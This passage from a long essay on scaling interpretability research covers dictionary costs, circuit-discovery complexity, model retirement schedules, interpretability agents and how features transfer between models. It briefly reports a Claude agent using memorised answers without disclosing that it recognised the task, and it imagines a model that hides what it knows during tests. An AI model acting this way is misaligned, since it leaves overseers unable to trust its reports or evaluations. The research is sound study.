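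Real projects require more than this because researchers train more than one dictionary per layer. The best-documented example is *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, released so that researchers outside industry would not have to train their own. It covers three places in every layer of the 2B and 9B models: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million entries in total, and there are more than 2,000 autoencoders including the versions trained at different levels of sparsity. For the 27B model, it covers only the residual stream, in three of 46 layers.

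This took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024). Gemma 2 9B therefore probably took roughly a third more computation to train than GPT-3, although it has about one twentieth of the weights. Training computation kept growing while models shrank, so a tool whose computation depends on the model's size needed less computation relative to training.

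Storage was the other large expense. Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations to disk so that they could train many autoencoders on them. The activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, roughly 14 kilobytes per token. The whole project used about 20 pebibytes. They still found this at least ten times cheaper than running the model again for each autoencoder. Storage per token grows with the number of layers times the width, while the number of weights grows with the number of layers times the width squared. If both the layers and the width double, the model becomes eight times larger but its activations become only four times larger.

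Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor to *Gemma Scope*, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. It reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained weights. The five Gemma 3 models it covers have about 44 billion weights in total, so the tools again have more than 20 times as many weights as the models.

Collecting activations from a single layer of a far larger model can cost little. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire describes collecting them for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. Its engineers modified software built for serving models to customers so that it copied out the activations without slowing the model much. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such machines finished in six hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the price Erdil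 assumes for one recent type of GPU, the collection would cost about $1,400. The compressed data took up 33 terabytes. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the data and used its features to steer the model's reasoning.

Tools that follow a computation from layer to layer are harder to scale. In the kind of network that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. With 60 layers, this takes 60 encoders but 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 decoders. At a million features per layer and d = 8,192, the total is about 15 trillion weights, compared with one trillion for separate autoencoders. The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives the difficulty of training and evaluating multi-layer tools as one reason the project was harder than its predecessor. According to *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*,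 a download page for part of the set, Google released these cross-layer versions only for the models with 270 million and one billion weights.

Even with such a network, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of their prompts. They chose the prompts themselves, so the result doesn't mean the method gives insight into a quarter of everything the model does.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

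Computational complexity may be an obstacle, as well as money and storage. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many natural questions about circuits are computationally hard, even for someone who can read every weight.

They study networks made only of MLP layers, and treat a circuit as a set of neurons. One of their problems goes as follows. Given a network M, an input x and a limit u, find a circuit C with at most u neurons that gives the same output on x as the whole network:

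C(x) = M(x), with |C| ≤ u

A researcher can easily check a proposed circuit by switching off everything else and running the network, but finding a circuit is hard. A network with 1,000 neurons contains about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 neurons, and testing them all at a billion sets per second would take about 10²⁵ years.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. A method that solved it quickly on every network, without testing them all, could therefore be used to solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists have failed to solve quickly for decades. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The problem is still hard when the network is shallow, and guaranteeing a circuit close to the smallest size is hard too. The same is true of finding a small set of neurons whose removal, clamping or patching changes the output.

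The problem gets even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult, because 100 binary inputs can be combined in about 10³⁰ ways. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs.

Some questions are easy, however. Checking each neuron in turn is enough to find those that respond strongly to every input in one set and weakly to every input in another. It is also easy to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, one that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it. The behaviour is present with every neuron on and absent with every neuron off, so if a researcher switches neurons off one by one, in any order, it must disappear at some point. To find that point quickly, the researcher switches off the first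 half of the neurons at once. If the behaviour survives, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Halving the range each time takes about 19 steps for a network as large as GPT-2 XL. The circuit is the neuron at which the behaviour disappears plus all those after it in the order, and it may still contain thousands of neurons that do nothing useful.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods often find circuits of this kind. One such method removes components one at a time and keeps each removal that does little harm. It runs fast, so it is unlikely to be solving the hard problem, but the circuits it finds can still help predict or change behaviour.

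These worst-case results show that, if the usual assumption is right, no fast method works on every network. But trained networks are a very special subset and might have structure that makes their circuits easy to find. Engineers routinely solve large instances of some NP-complete problems, such as checking whether a long logical formula can be true, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the single-input circuit problem into that form. They are still pessimistic about trained networks because existing methods often disagree with one another or find unfaithful circuits.

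Researchers also may not need to find the smallest circuit. A biologist can explain how a heart pumps blood without proving that no smaller set of cells could do it. The proofs matter more to someone who wants a guarantee, for instance that a model contains no other route to a dangerous behaviour.

The proofs don't show that networks are harder to reverse-engineer than organisms. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), by the same three researchers, concludes that full access to a network does not remove the difficulty. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) had already proved a similar result for cognitive systems in general, assuming that researchers had overcome all the practical obstacles. The worm *C. elegans* has the simplest nervous system that biologists commonly study,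 but its 302 nerve cells still have about 10⁹¹ possible sets, too many to search exhaustively.

### Animals that stay the same size

The worm does have a different advantage, which is that its nervous system has stayed the same size. It had 302 nerve cells when biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, so every improvement in microscopes, genetic tools or computers since then has made the same animal easier to study. Biologists moved on to larger brains when their instruments allowed it. The wiring diagram of the adult fly, which has about 460 times as many nerve cells, came about 38 years after the worm's. OpenAI increased the size of its models by a larger factor than that between GPT-1 and GPT-3.

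Still, biologists are also a long way from the human brain, the one many of them most want to understand. It has about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. That gap is fixed, which makes it easier to plan for, but it is far larger than the one between Gemma 3 27B and a trillion-weight model. Interpretability researchers can also keep studying an old model. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL three years after the first survey of its neurons and found most of his sample readable. But few people need to know what GPT-2 XL might do, whereas worm biologists are often interested in the worm itself or in chemistry it shares with humans.

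### Methods that get relatively cheaper

Some methods hardly depend on model size. A linear probe on a stream of 8,192 numbers has about 8,192 weights, and most of the compute goes to running the model on enough examples. A single activation patch takes about as much compute as one more run. But researchers can use these methods only to answer a specific question, which they have to think of first.

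A survey of neurons is broader and doesn't require training a dictionary. Arora and colleagues built a complete method for tracing circuits directly in MLP neurons. The number of neurons also grows more slowly than the number of weights. GPT-3 has 117 times as many weights as GPT-2 XL but only about 15 times as many neurons, because each of its neurons has more weights.

Mixture-of-experts models have more neurons than other models with a stream of the same width. In today's common design, each neuron has about 3d weights, where d is the stream's width. If d is about 7,000 and nearly all the weights of a trillion-weight model belong to its experts, the model has nearly 50 million neurons. That is a lot to label, but it is within a factor of two of the number of entries that Lieberum and colleagues trained for models with at most 27 billion weights.

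Cammarata thinks size may even help, because larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. He reports that results on models with trillions of weights were similar to those from his Qwen audit. But narrower neurons also divide a general behaviour among more units. If a small model has one neuron for cars and a large one has 50 for different kinds of car, each of the 50 is easier to label, but an account of how the large model handles cars in general has to cover them all. According to Hindustan Times, it is too early to tell whether the approach will scale to frontier models.

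### Handing the work to AI agents

Nobody can label 50 million neurons by hand, so all of these plans depend on automation. In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 worked only from a fixed list of passages. Newer systems, including the one Tigges and colleagues used to describe neurons, let AI agents choose their own experiments.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent from the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that human researchers had already described. The circuits ranged from 8 to 64 attention heads, and the largest model was LLaMA-7B. The agent did not have to find the circuits. For each component, it received 20 prompts for the task and could look at attention patterns, patch activations, and see which tokens an intermediate result favoured. In each round it studied the latest results, wrote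 three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. Another step then grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched those in the original papers.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. Its explanations were competitive with the human ones but did not consistently match them. A simpler system did about as well, even though it explained each component in one attempt from a fixed set of experimental results and could not run more experiments.

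Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the comparison with human answers, some of which were doubtful. A published analysis had described one head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that described the head correctly would have lost marks.

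Claude also already knew some of the answers. In one task, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for this task, it listed particular heads and their jobs without running any experiment. The researchers could easily have missed this if they hadn't asked directly, because Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during its analysis and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms.

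To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. If Claude were only reciting from memory, the shuffled results would make little difference. Accuracy hardly changed until they made up about 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. So Claude did use the evidence, but its steady accuracy before the drop could mean either that it filled gaps from memory or that it could detect the pattern despite the noise.

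They also proposed a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions, so the size of the change measures how different the heads are. They scored groupings from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more similar to their own group than to the others. For the LLaMA-7B circuit, random groupings averaged −0.24, the agent's −0.13 and the human researchers' 0.17. The agent did better on the smaller circuits, with averages close to zero, but human groupings scored higher on average in all five circuits tested. One human grouping scored only 0.02, which could reflect a mistake by the experts or a flaw in the test.

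The cost of surveying a whole model depends on how much work each neuron takes. At 14 tool calls per neuron, 50 million neurons would take 700 million calls. The survey would cost $5 million if an agent could describe a neuron for ten cents, and $50 million at a dollar per neuron. A frontier developer could afford even the higher amount, but most university groups couldn't afford $5 million.

Checking the results could take more computation than producing them. The swap test compares every pair of heads, so the 64 heads in LLaMA-7B require 2,016 comparisons. Each comparison uses two kinds of swap on 40 prompts, which brings the total to about 160,000 runs. Fifty million neurons form more than 10¹⁵ pairs. Tigges and colleagues test a description by using it to predict when the neuron fires. The work this takes grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, but the method tests each neuron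 separately, so it can't detect what neurons do together.

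## Replacement: how long a model stays worth studying

A $5 million survey of a frontier model's neurons is worth the money only if the model still matters when the survey ends. Developers now release models so often that it might not. But how long a model matters depends on the measure used, because a model can lose its place as the most capable within weeks and still have many users a year later.

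### Time at the top and time in service

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of capability and tracks which model scores highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus then overtook it, the first of 17 new leaders between February 2024 and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

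Epoch AI counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. In February 2026, for example, GPT-5.3 Codex passed GPT-5.2 Pro by 1.1 points, but the uncertainty range on its score was about ten points wide. Several models would have led for moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. The gains from one leader to the next are also smaller than in GPT-4's time, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, so a new leader may differ less from its predecessor.

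Releases did not slow in the autumn. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January and 18 November 2026, or about one a week. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came out a day apart in November, and Fable soon passed Carbon on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). However, some of these products share a network. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) says Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, so an account of that network would cover most of both products.

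A rival's release is also a weak reason to stop studying a model that people still use. GPT-5 led Epoch AI's index for 61 days from its release in August 2025, but OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT for about six months. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it will stay in the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models, until 11 December 2026, 491 days after its release.

OpenAI typically keeps a model in its own products for about six months. GPT-5.2 Thinking was in ChatGPT for 176 days, based on the retirement date in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and scheduled it to leave ChatGPT on 14 October, after 174 days, while keeping it in the API. GPT-5.1 was in ChatGPT for only 118 days, but OpenAI will keep it in the API until April 2027. By contrast, OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the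 API in July 2025, less than five months after its release, but kept it in ChatGPT until June 2026, as The Decoder reported.

These dates may not show every replacement. ShaggyBeats complained on OpenAI's forum that a ChatGPT setting had changed models without warning (*Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*). The reply was that GPT-5.5 was still the default for quick answers, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol now ran the settings that reason for longer.

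Anthropic's models once lasted longer than they do now. By the dates on endoflife.date, a volunteer-run site, Claude 3 Opus spent 22 months in the API. Every model Anthropic released from October 2024 to November 2025 and has since retired or scheduled for retirement gets 12 to 16 months. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most models, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. Other companies that offer the models set their own schedules. GitHub (2026) scheduled Claude Opus 4.6 for removal from its coding assistant, Copilot, on 1 September 2026, seven months after the model's release. Anthropic will keep it in its own API until at least February 2027.

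Retiring a model has little effect on research into its internals. The developer's staff can keep running the weights, and so can anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Outsiders never had the weights of closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude 3 Opus, so they lose only the chance to test how the model responds to new prompts. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists that loss among the drawbacks of retirement, because researchers can no longer compare old models with new ones.

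A successor's arrival matters more, because the most pressing safety questions are then about the new model. Anthropic released five new versions of Claude Opus in the 302 days after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, or about one every 60 days. At that rate, two newer versions would be out by the time a research group that needs four months to explain an Opus model had finished.

### How long the tools take

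Outside researchers need both an open-weight model and tools that fit it. The table gives the delay between the model's release and the tool's release for some well-known cases. The tools include dictionaries, transcoders (networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using features), and a type of lens that translates activations in the middle of a model into words. Each delay is an upper limit, because someone may have posted a smaller tool for the same model earlier.

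| Model | Released | Public tool or study | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | Gemma Scope: dictionaries for every layer | July 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | Llama Scope: dictionaries for every layer | October 2024 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Goodfire's dictionary for one layer | April 2025 | 3 months |
| Gemma 3, up to 27B | March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2: dictionaries and transcoders for every layer | December 2025 | 9 months |
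| Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | J++ lens | October 2026 | 6 months |
| Qwen3.6 35B | April 2026 | Neuron descriptions by Tigges and colleagues | November 2026 | 7 months |

The delays seem to get longer, but the projects differ too much in size to show a trend. Goodfire covered one layer of R1, while Google DeepMind covered every layer of a whole family of models. The two Gemma rows are the closest to a fair comparison. Gemma 2 was Google's newest open model for about 260 days, and researchers had the dictionaries for all but the first five weeks. Gemma 3 was the newest for 386 days, until Gemma 4 came out in April 2026, and researchers had the tools for only about the last quarter of that time.

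When the tools for studying Gemma 3 27B came out in December 2025, the best model scored almost 155 on Epoch AI's index. Gemma 3 27B scores 131, close to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Some open-weight models are more capable than Gemma 3, but even the best have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If a tool for studying an open-weight model takes another six months to come out, outsiders are studying capabilities that closed models had ten months earlier.

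Many researchers use a much older model because it is small and familiar. Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, June 2026) tested a new kind of dictionary on Qwen2.5-7B, which was then 21 months old. Using an older model is sensible for testing whether a method works, but it becomes a problem if nobody later tries the method on a model that people are worried about.

Some tools take much less work to refit. The lens in the table starts from a Jacobian, a grid of numbers showing how much a tiny change in each activation at one layer would change the model's later results. The original version, the J-lens, averages these grids over many tokens into one per layer. A researcher multiplies a layer's activations by its grid to see which words they point towards.

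Some tokens contribute very noisy grids, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sort the activations into clusters, calculate a grid for each cluster, and combine the grids using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, this J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did, though they present the work as preliminary. The J++ lens still has only one grid per layer, so it can be used anywhere the J-lens was. For a new model, researchers have to recalculate the grids, but they don't have to train and label a dictionary of a million features. However, the lens gives only a list of words and doesn't explain how the model computed them.

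Inside a developer the delay can be zero or negative, because staff have the weights before the public has the model. Google released the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has two billion weights, on the same day as the dictionaries for it. For Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, Anthropic's system card (the report on a model's abilities and risks that is released with it) already included work with dictionary features. According to Der and colleagues, the team isolated groups of relevant features using contrastive prompts, which are pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the situation looks like a test. Researchers run both prompts and keep the features whose activity differs between them.

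Staff who start early, however, are studying a model that is still changing. Training continues until shortly before release, so a dictionary made from an earlier version may fit the final weights less well, and someone has to check. Larger studies have still come out after the model's release. Anthropic published its dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet 11 weeks after releasing the model and only a month before releasing the next Sonnet. Lindsey and colleagues published their circuits for Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after its release, and Anthropic retired the model 11 months after that publication.

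### What a new architecture breaks

These delays apply only if researchers can use the same method on the new model. They mostly have been able to since 2020, because leading language models have remained transformers. But developers do change parts of the design, and after some changes neither the method nor the earlier results apply to the new model.

The mixture of experts is the change researchers have had the most time to get used to. For each token, the router picks the few experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs:

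output = p₁·E₁(stream) + … + pₖ·Eₖ(stream)

Here E₁ to Eₖ are the selected experts, and p₁ to pₖ are the weights the router gives them. Suppose a team has a working transcoder for an ordinary model, uses it to trace circuits as Lindsey and colleagues did, and wants one for a model of this kind.

1. The team first retrains the transcoder. It would have to do this for any new model, because the old transcoder imitates a different layer.
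2. Next it has to deal with jumps. Suppose the layer uses one expert at a time, and the router gives expert A a score of 0.51 and expert B 0.49. A tiny change in the stream can reverse the order, and the layer then switches to a different function. A transcoder whose features use ReLU changes continuously, so it goes wrong near these switches. The team can give the transcoder the router's choice as an extra input, or train a separate one for each expert.
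3. It also needs more text. If a layer has 128 experts and uses eight per token, the average expert processes one token in 16. Collecting as many examples for one expert as for an ordinary layer takes about 16 times as much text.
4. Then it has to redesign the map of the circuit. To trace influence from one feature to another, the method holds some nonlinear parts of the model fixed at the values they had for that prompt. If the team holds the router's choice fixed too, the map can't explain why those experts were chosen. The router needs a place of its own on the map.
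5. Finally, the team has to run each intervention twice. Suppressing a feature can make later routers pick different experts, so the measured effect combines the loss of the feature with a change of experts. Running the test once with the routers free and once with their original choices forced separates the two.

Interpretability methods can be adapted to mixture-of-experts models, and many need no redesign. A probe or sparse autoencoder on the residual stream works as before, because the experts add their results to it just as an ordinary MLP layer does. Goodfire's dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking and the neuron descriptions for Qwen3.6 35B were both made for mixture-of-experts models. But researchers still had to adapt some methods, and that took up part of the time when the models were new.

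New attention schemes cause a different problem. An ordinary attention head produces a table of how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, and a researcher can often guess what the head does by looking at it. The table takes a lot of computation for long texts, so some newer designs replace it in some or all layers with a fixed-size summary that the model updates at every token. In 2024, Ali and colleagues showed that the calculation in one such design, Mamba, is equivalent to a hidden form of attention. Researchers could recover something like the table, but only after working out the mathematics and altering their tools.

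Long reasoning makes interpretability tools harder to use, even when the architecture stays the same. Most of these tools are built to explain how a model chose one token. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before it answers makes 10,000 such choices, and each depends on the earlier ones. If 50 dictionary features are active per token, a researcher has 500,000 activations to examine in a single layer. Activation patching also gets harder, because two pieces of reasoning soon differ in wording and length, so they no longer line up token by token. Users of Claude Fable 5.2 cannot turn its reasoning off, so these difficulties are now a normal part of studying how a frontier model behaves.

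Der and colleagues built a new dictionary to try to deal with this. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train the autoencoder on the average, which gives 50 active features for the whole turn. In their example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary dictionary were about digits and arithmetic, while the dictionary trained on averages had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles.

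When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two kinds of dictionary, it chose the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones. Averaging loses detail by design. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand contributes only a thousandth of its strength, so the averaged features could easily miss a short but decisive step in a long chain of reasoning.

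Models might also reason without words. In the 2024 Coconut experiment, researchers at Meta trained GPT-2 to feed its final-layer activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Those steps produce no text, so people could not check them by reading the model's reasoning, or label a feature from the passages where it is active. A lens could still translate the activations into words, but training would not push the model to keep them close to any word.

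Part of the computation may also move out of the network. AI agents often keep notes and plans in files and reread them later. A probe that detects planning from the model's activations alone could miss a plan kept mostly in a file. Researchers who check the file may find the plan easier to read than activations.

### Keeping old models and reusing them

A model's weights can be kept after it is replaced. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude 3 Opus, which it retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic says it retires models because keeping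 them publicly available is costly and complex, and it hopes to make old ones available again at some point.

An archived model runs exactly as it did before if the developer also keeps its tokenizer and software, whereas a biologist can't restart an animal from frozen tissue. If a model in 2027 turns out to hide what it knows during tests, its developer could use the method that revealed this on archived models to find out when the behaviour began. Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models, because a developer that promises to keep its weights hasn't necessarily promised to share them. The archive also doesn't help anyone who has to decide next week whether a new model is safe to release, because the method that exposes a problem may not exist until that model has been archived too.

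Successive models may also share a base model. Developers train a base on a huge amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools, and they can release several products from one base. The Next Web reported that GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5. If so, the company went about 14 months without fully retraining a base, while it released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Those four may not all have had the same base, but 14 months is long enough for a project the size of Gemma Scope 2. And because the units of fine-tuned models still correspond to those of their base, a team inside the company could start each new study from the last one.

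When a new model shares its base with an old one, they differ in their further training, where the developer teaches a model what to refuse and how to act as an agent. A map of the shared base is least reliable for these behaviors, which matter most to someone judging the new release. There may also be little time to check what has changed. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 only two months after GPT-5.5, 9to5Mac reported. When a new base does arrive, the model may have changed most, and the team has to start its map again.

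The other reply is that researchers can still learn something general from a retired model. Few people use GPT-2 for serious work any more, but it remains useful for studying how attention heads copy names or how later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones. Even if all these findings held in later models, evaluators would still have to run experiments on each new model. An evaluator who knows that later layers compensate can hold them fixed to better test what a component does, but still has to run that test on the new model to learn whether it can tell when it is being tested.

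## No stable species: what knowledge carries over between models

Biologists have studied the worm *C. elegans* for about 60 years. A nerve cell described in the 1970s is in the same place in today's worms, with much the same connections. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, study a succession of models, some closely related and some not, and have only recently begun to measure how much of what they learn about one model holds for another.

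### What a stable species made possible

Sydney Brenner, a biologist in Cambridge, chose the worm *C. elegans* in the 1960s to study how genes build a nervous system and how that system produces behaviour (Emmons, 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*). He needed an animal that bred easily, behaved in interesting ways and was small enough for someone to map every neural connection. The worm is a millimetre long and completes its life cycle in three and a half days. Brenner's original idea was to use a related species, *C. briggsae*, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in genome research. That species might have worked nearly as well, as long as everyone had used it.

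Most *C. elegans* laboratories use the same strain, N2, which descends from worms isolated in Bristol in 1951. Unlike most animals, the species survives freezing, so laboratories can store a strain and thaw it years later. N2 differs somewhat from wild worms because it lived in the laboratory for many generations before anyone froze it. *C. elegans outside the Petri dish* mentions several mutations that became fixed in the strain, some of which seem to suit life on an agar plate. But all the laboratories that use N2 are studying worms with the same peculiarities.

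In 1974 Brenner published methods for finding and mapping mutations in the worm *C. elegans*, along with about 300 mutants. By the early 1980s his colleagues had traced every cell division from the egg to the adult. The wiring diagram followed in 1986 and the genome in 1998. A stock centre keeps mutant strains and sends them to laboratories on request. WormBase, a shared database, has collected the field's findings on genes since about 2000 (*WormBase in 2022* gives its age as 22 years). Researchers still use the 1986 diagram, and *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* describes newer work that fills its gaps.

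These resources are useful partly because they can be combined. John Sulston had drawn the pattern of cell divisions that produces a group of cells in the worm's nerve cord, and John White had been tracing the wiring of the same region. Looking at Sulston's drawings, White saw that the same branch in the pattern of divisions produced the same class of motor neuron every time. They had studied different worms with different kinds of microscope, but they could combine their results because these cells divide in the same pattern in every worm.

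Sulston and Martin Chalfie then used the wiring diagram to explain how the worm responds to touch. Some cells just under the worm's skin contained unusually large microtubules, the protein tubes that run through a cell, and looked as if they might sense touch. When the researchers killed these cells with a laser, the worm stopped responding to a gentle stroke from an eyebrow hair. In the diagram, touch cells in the tail connect to the circuit for moving forwards, and those in the head connect to the circuit for backing away. Researchers also found mutants with defective touch cells, which led them to the genes involved. Emmons acknowledges that many other behaviours have been much harder to trace.

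All this depends on the worms sharing a genome and developing in a way that turns it into nearly the same nervous system each time. White's team needed that similarity to make the diagram, because none of their sets of images covered a whole worm. They matched up cells where the sets overlapped and combined several animals into one diagram.

A shared genome does not guarantee identical wiring. *The Interscutularis Muscle Connectome* maps the nerve cells that control a small muscle in mice and shows that each cell branches in its own way. The left and right versions of a cell in one mouse differed as much as versions from different mice, although their genes were identical. In flies, the wiring is partly repeatable. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, more than half of the connections did not recur reliably from one brain map to another, but most of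 those were weak. The highly reliable connections made up only 7–16% of the total but contained 50–70% of the synapses.

Two copies of a neural network are more alike than any two worms, since every weight is the same. Two networks trained separately usually start from different random weights, and if they come from different companies, they also have different designs and training data. A chat model is much more similar to its base model, because its training starts from the base model's weights. If findings transfer between networks as they do between animals, they should transfer best between models with a common ancestor.

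### The models researchers have had in common

InceptionV1 came closest to being for interpretability what the worm C. elegans is for biology. Olah and his collaborators sorted its early neurons into families, which *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* catalogues. One family, the complex Gabors, detects an edge at a particular angle regardless of its exact position or which side is darker. Each of these neurons combines several simpler edge detectors, including pairs that respond to the same edge with dark and light swapped. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah describes thousands of "footholds", neurons his group understood and whose connections it knew, which made the rest of the network much easier to explore. When Cammarata went back to InceptionV1 in 2026 to argue against superposition, he could start from neurons he had known for years.

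GPT-2 Small played a similar role in research on attention heads. In 2022 researchers identified the circuit it uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Later work on copy suppression, self-repair and interpretability agents returned to the same circuit.

Pythia, a family of open-weight models from the research group EleutherAI, lets researchers see how a network develops. Each model has 154 saved checkpoints, from before the first training step to the last. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and all learned from the same data. Researchers studying Gemma 2 can share Gemma Scope, the large set of dictionaries from Google DeepMind. At least three of the transfer studies described below used those dictionaries instead of training their own from scratch.

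So knowledge has accumulated, but around four subjects in succession. Olah's point that everyone can study the same model holds only while researchers keep choosing the same one. In November 2026 the Goodfire team published its neuron descriptions for a Qwen3.6 model, and another group published experiments on Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. Nobody could use a label from InceptionV1 or GPT-2 Small directly in any of these models. A new language model makes older ones less relevant. Worm biologists could have switched species too, but they had little reason to, since discovering a new worm doesn't make the old one less relevant.

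### From a base model to its chat version

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) studies models that misbehave widely after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Its method relied on the models sharing a base model. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 2.1 million entries on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using ordinary documents, then applied it without retraining to chat conversations in further-trained versions of that model.

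How well a base model's dictionary works on the chat version depends on what one measures. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) replaced the activations of Gemma 2 2B with reconstructions from a dictionary for the base version. This raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and by 0.886 in the chat model, so the dictionary fits both about equally, but neither very well. For comparison, *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the losses of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium differ by only 0.3 on the same collection of web pages. Web pages are also an easy test of whether the dictionary fits the chat model, because chat training mostly affects how the model behaves in conversations.

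Lieberum and colleagues trained a few dictionaries directly on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and compared them with their base-model dictionaries, which also transferred to the chat model. They speculate that chat training mostly changes how strongly the old features are active, and adds some new features that matter little for predicting the next token. This would explain why using the base dictionaries noticeably worsens reconstruction of the chat model's activations but has a smaller effect on its predictions.

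Those few new features could be the ones a safety evaluator cares about. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested how well a dictionary could reconstruct a direction that controls whether Gemma refuses a request. The base dictionary's reconstruction had a similarity of 0.86 to the true direction, where 1 means identical, and extra training on chat data raised this to 0.98. Squaring the similarity gives the share of the direction captured, which rose from 74% to 96%, though the paper treats the improvement as slight. The base dictionary therefore missed about a quarter of the refusal direction, while doing about as well as the retrained one on ordinary measures of loss.

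### Comparing two models directly

Instead of reusing one model's dictionary, researchers can train a single dictionary on both models at once. This is a crosscoder. Each entry has one activation, f, but two directions, one for each model:

base activations ≈ f₁ · d₁(base) + f₂ · d₂(base) + …

chat activations ≈ f₁ · d₁(chat) + f₂ · d₂(chat) + …

If an entry's two directions are about equally long, the two models share the feature. If the base direction's length is close to zero, chat training seems to have created the feature. A researcher could then study only the chat-only entries, which would save a lot of work whenever a new release shares a base with an old one.

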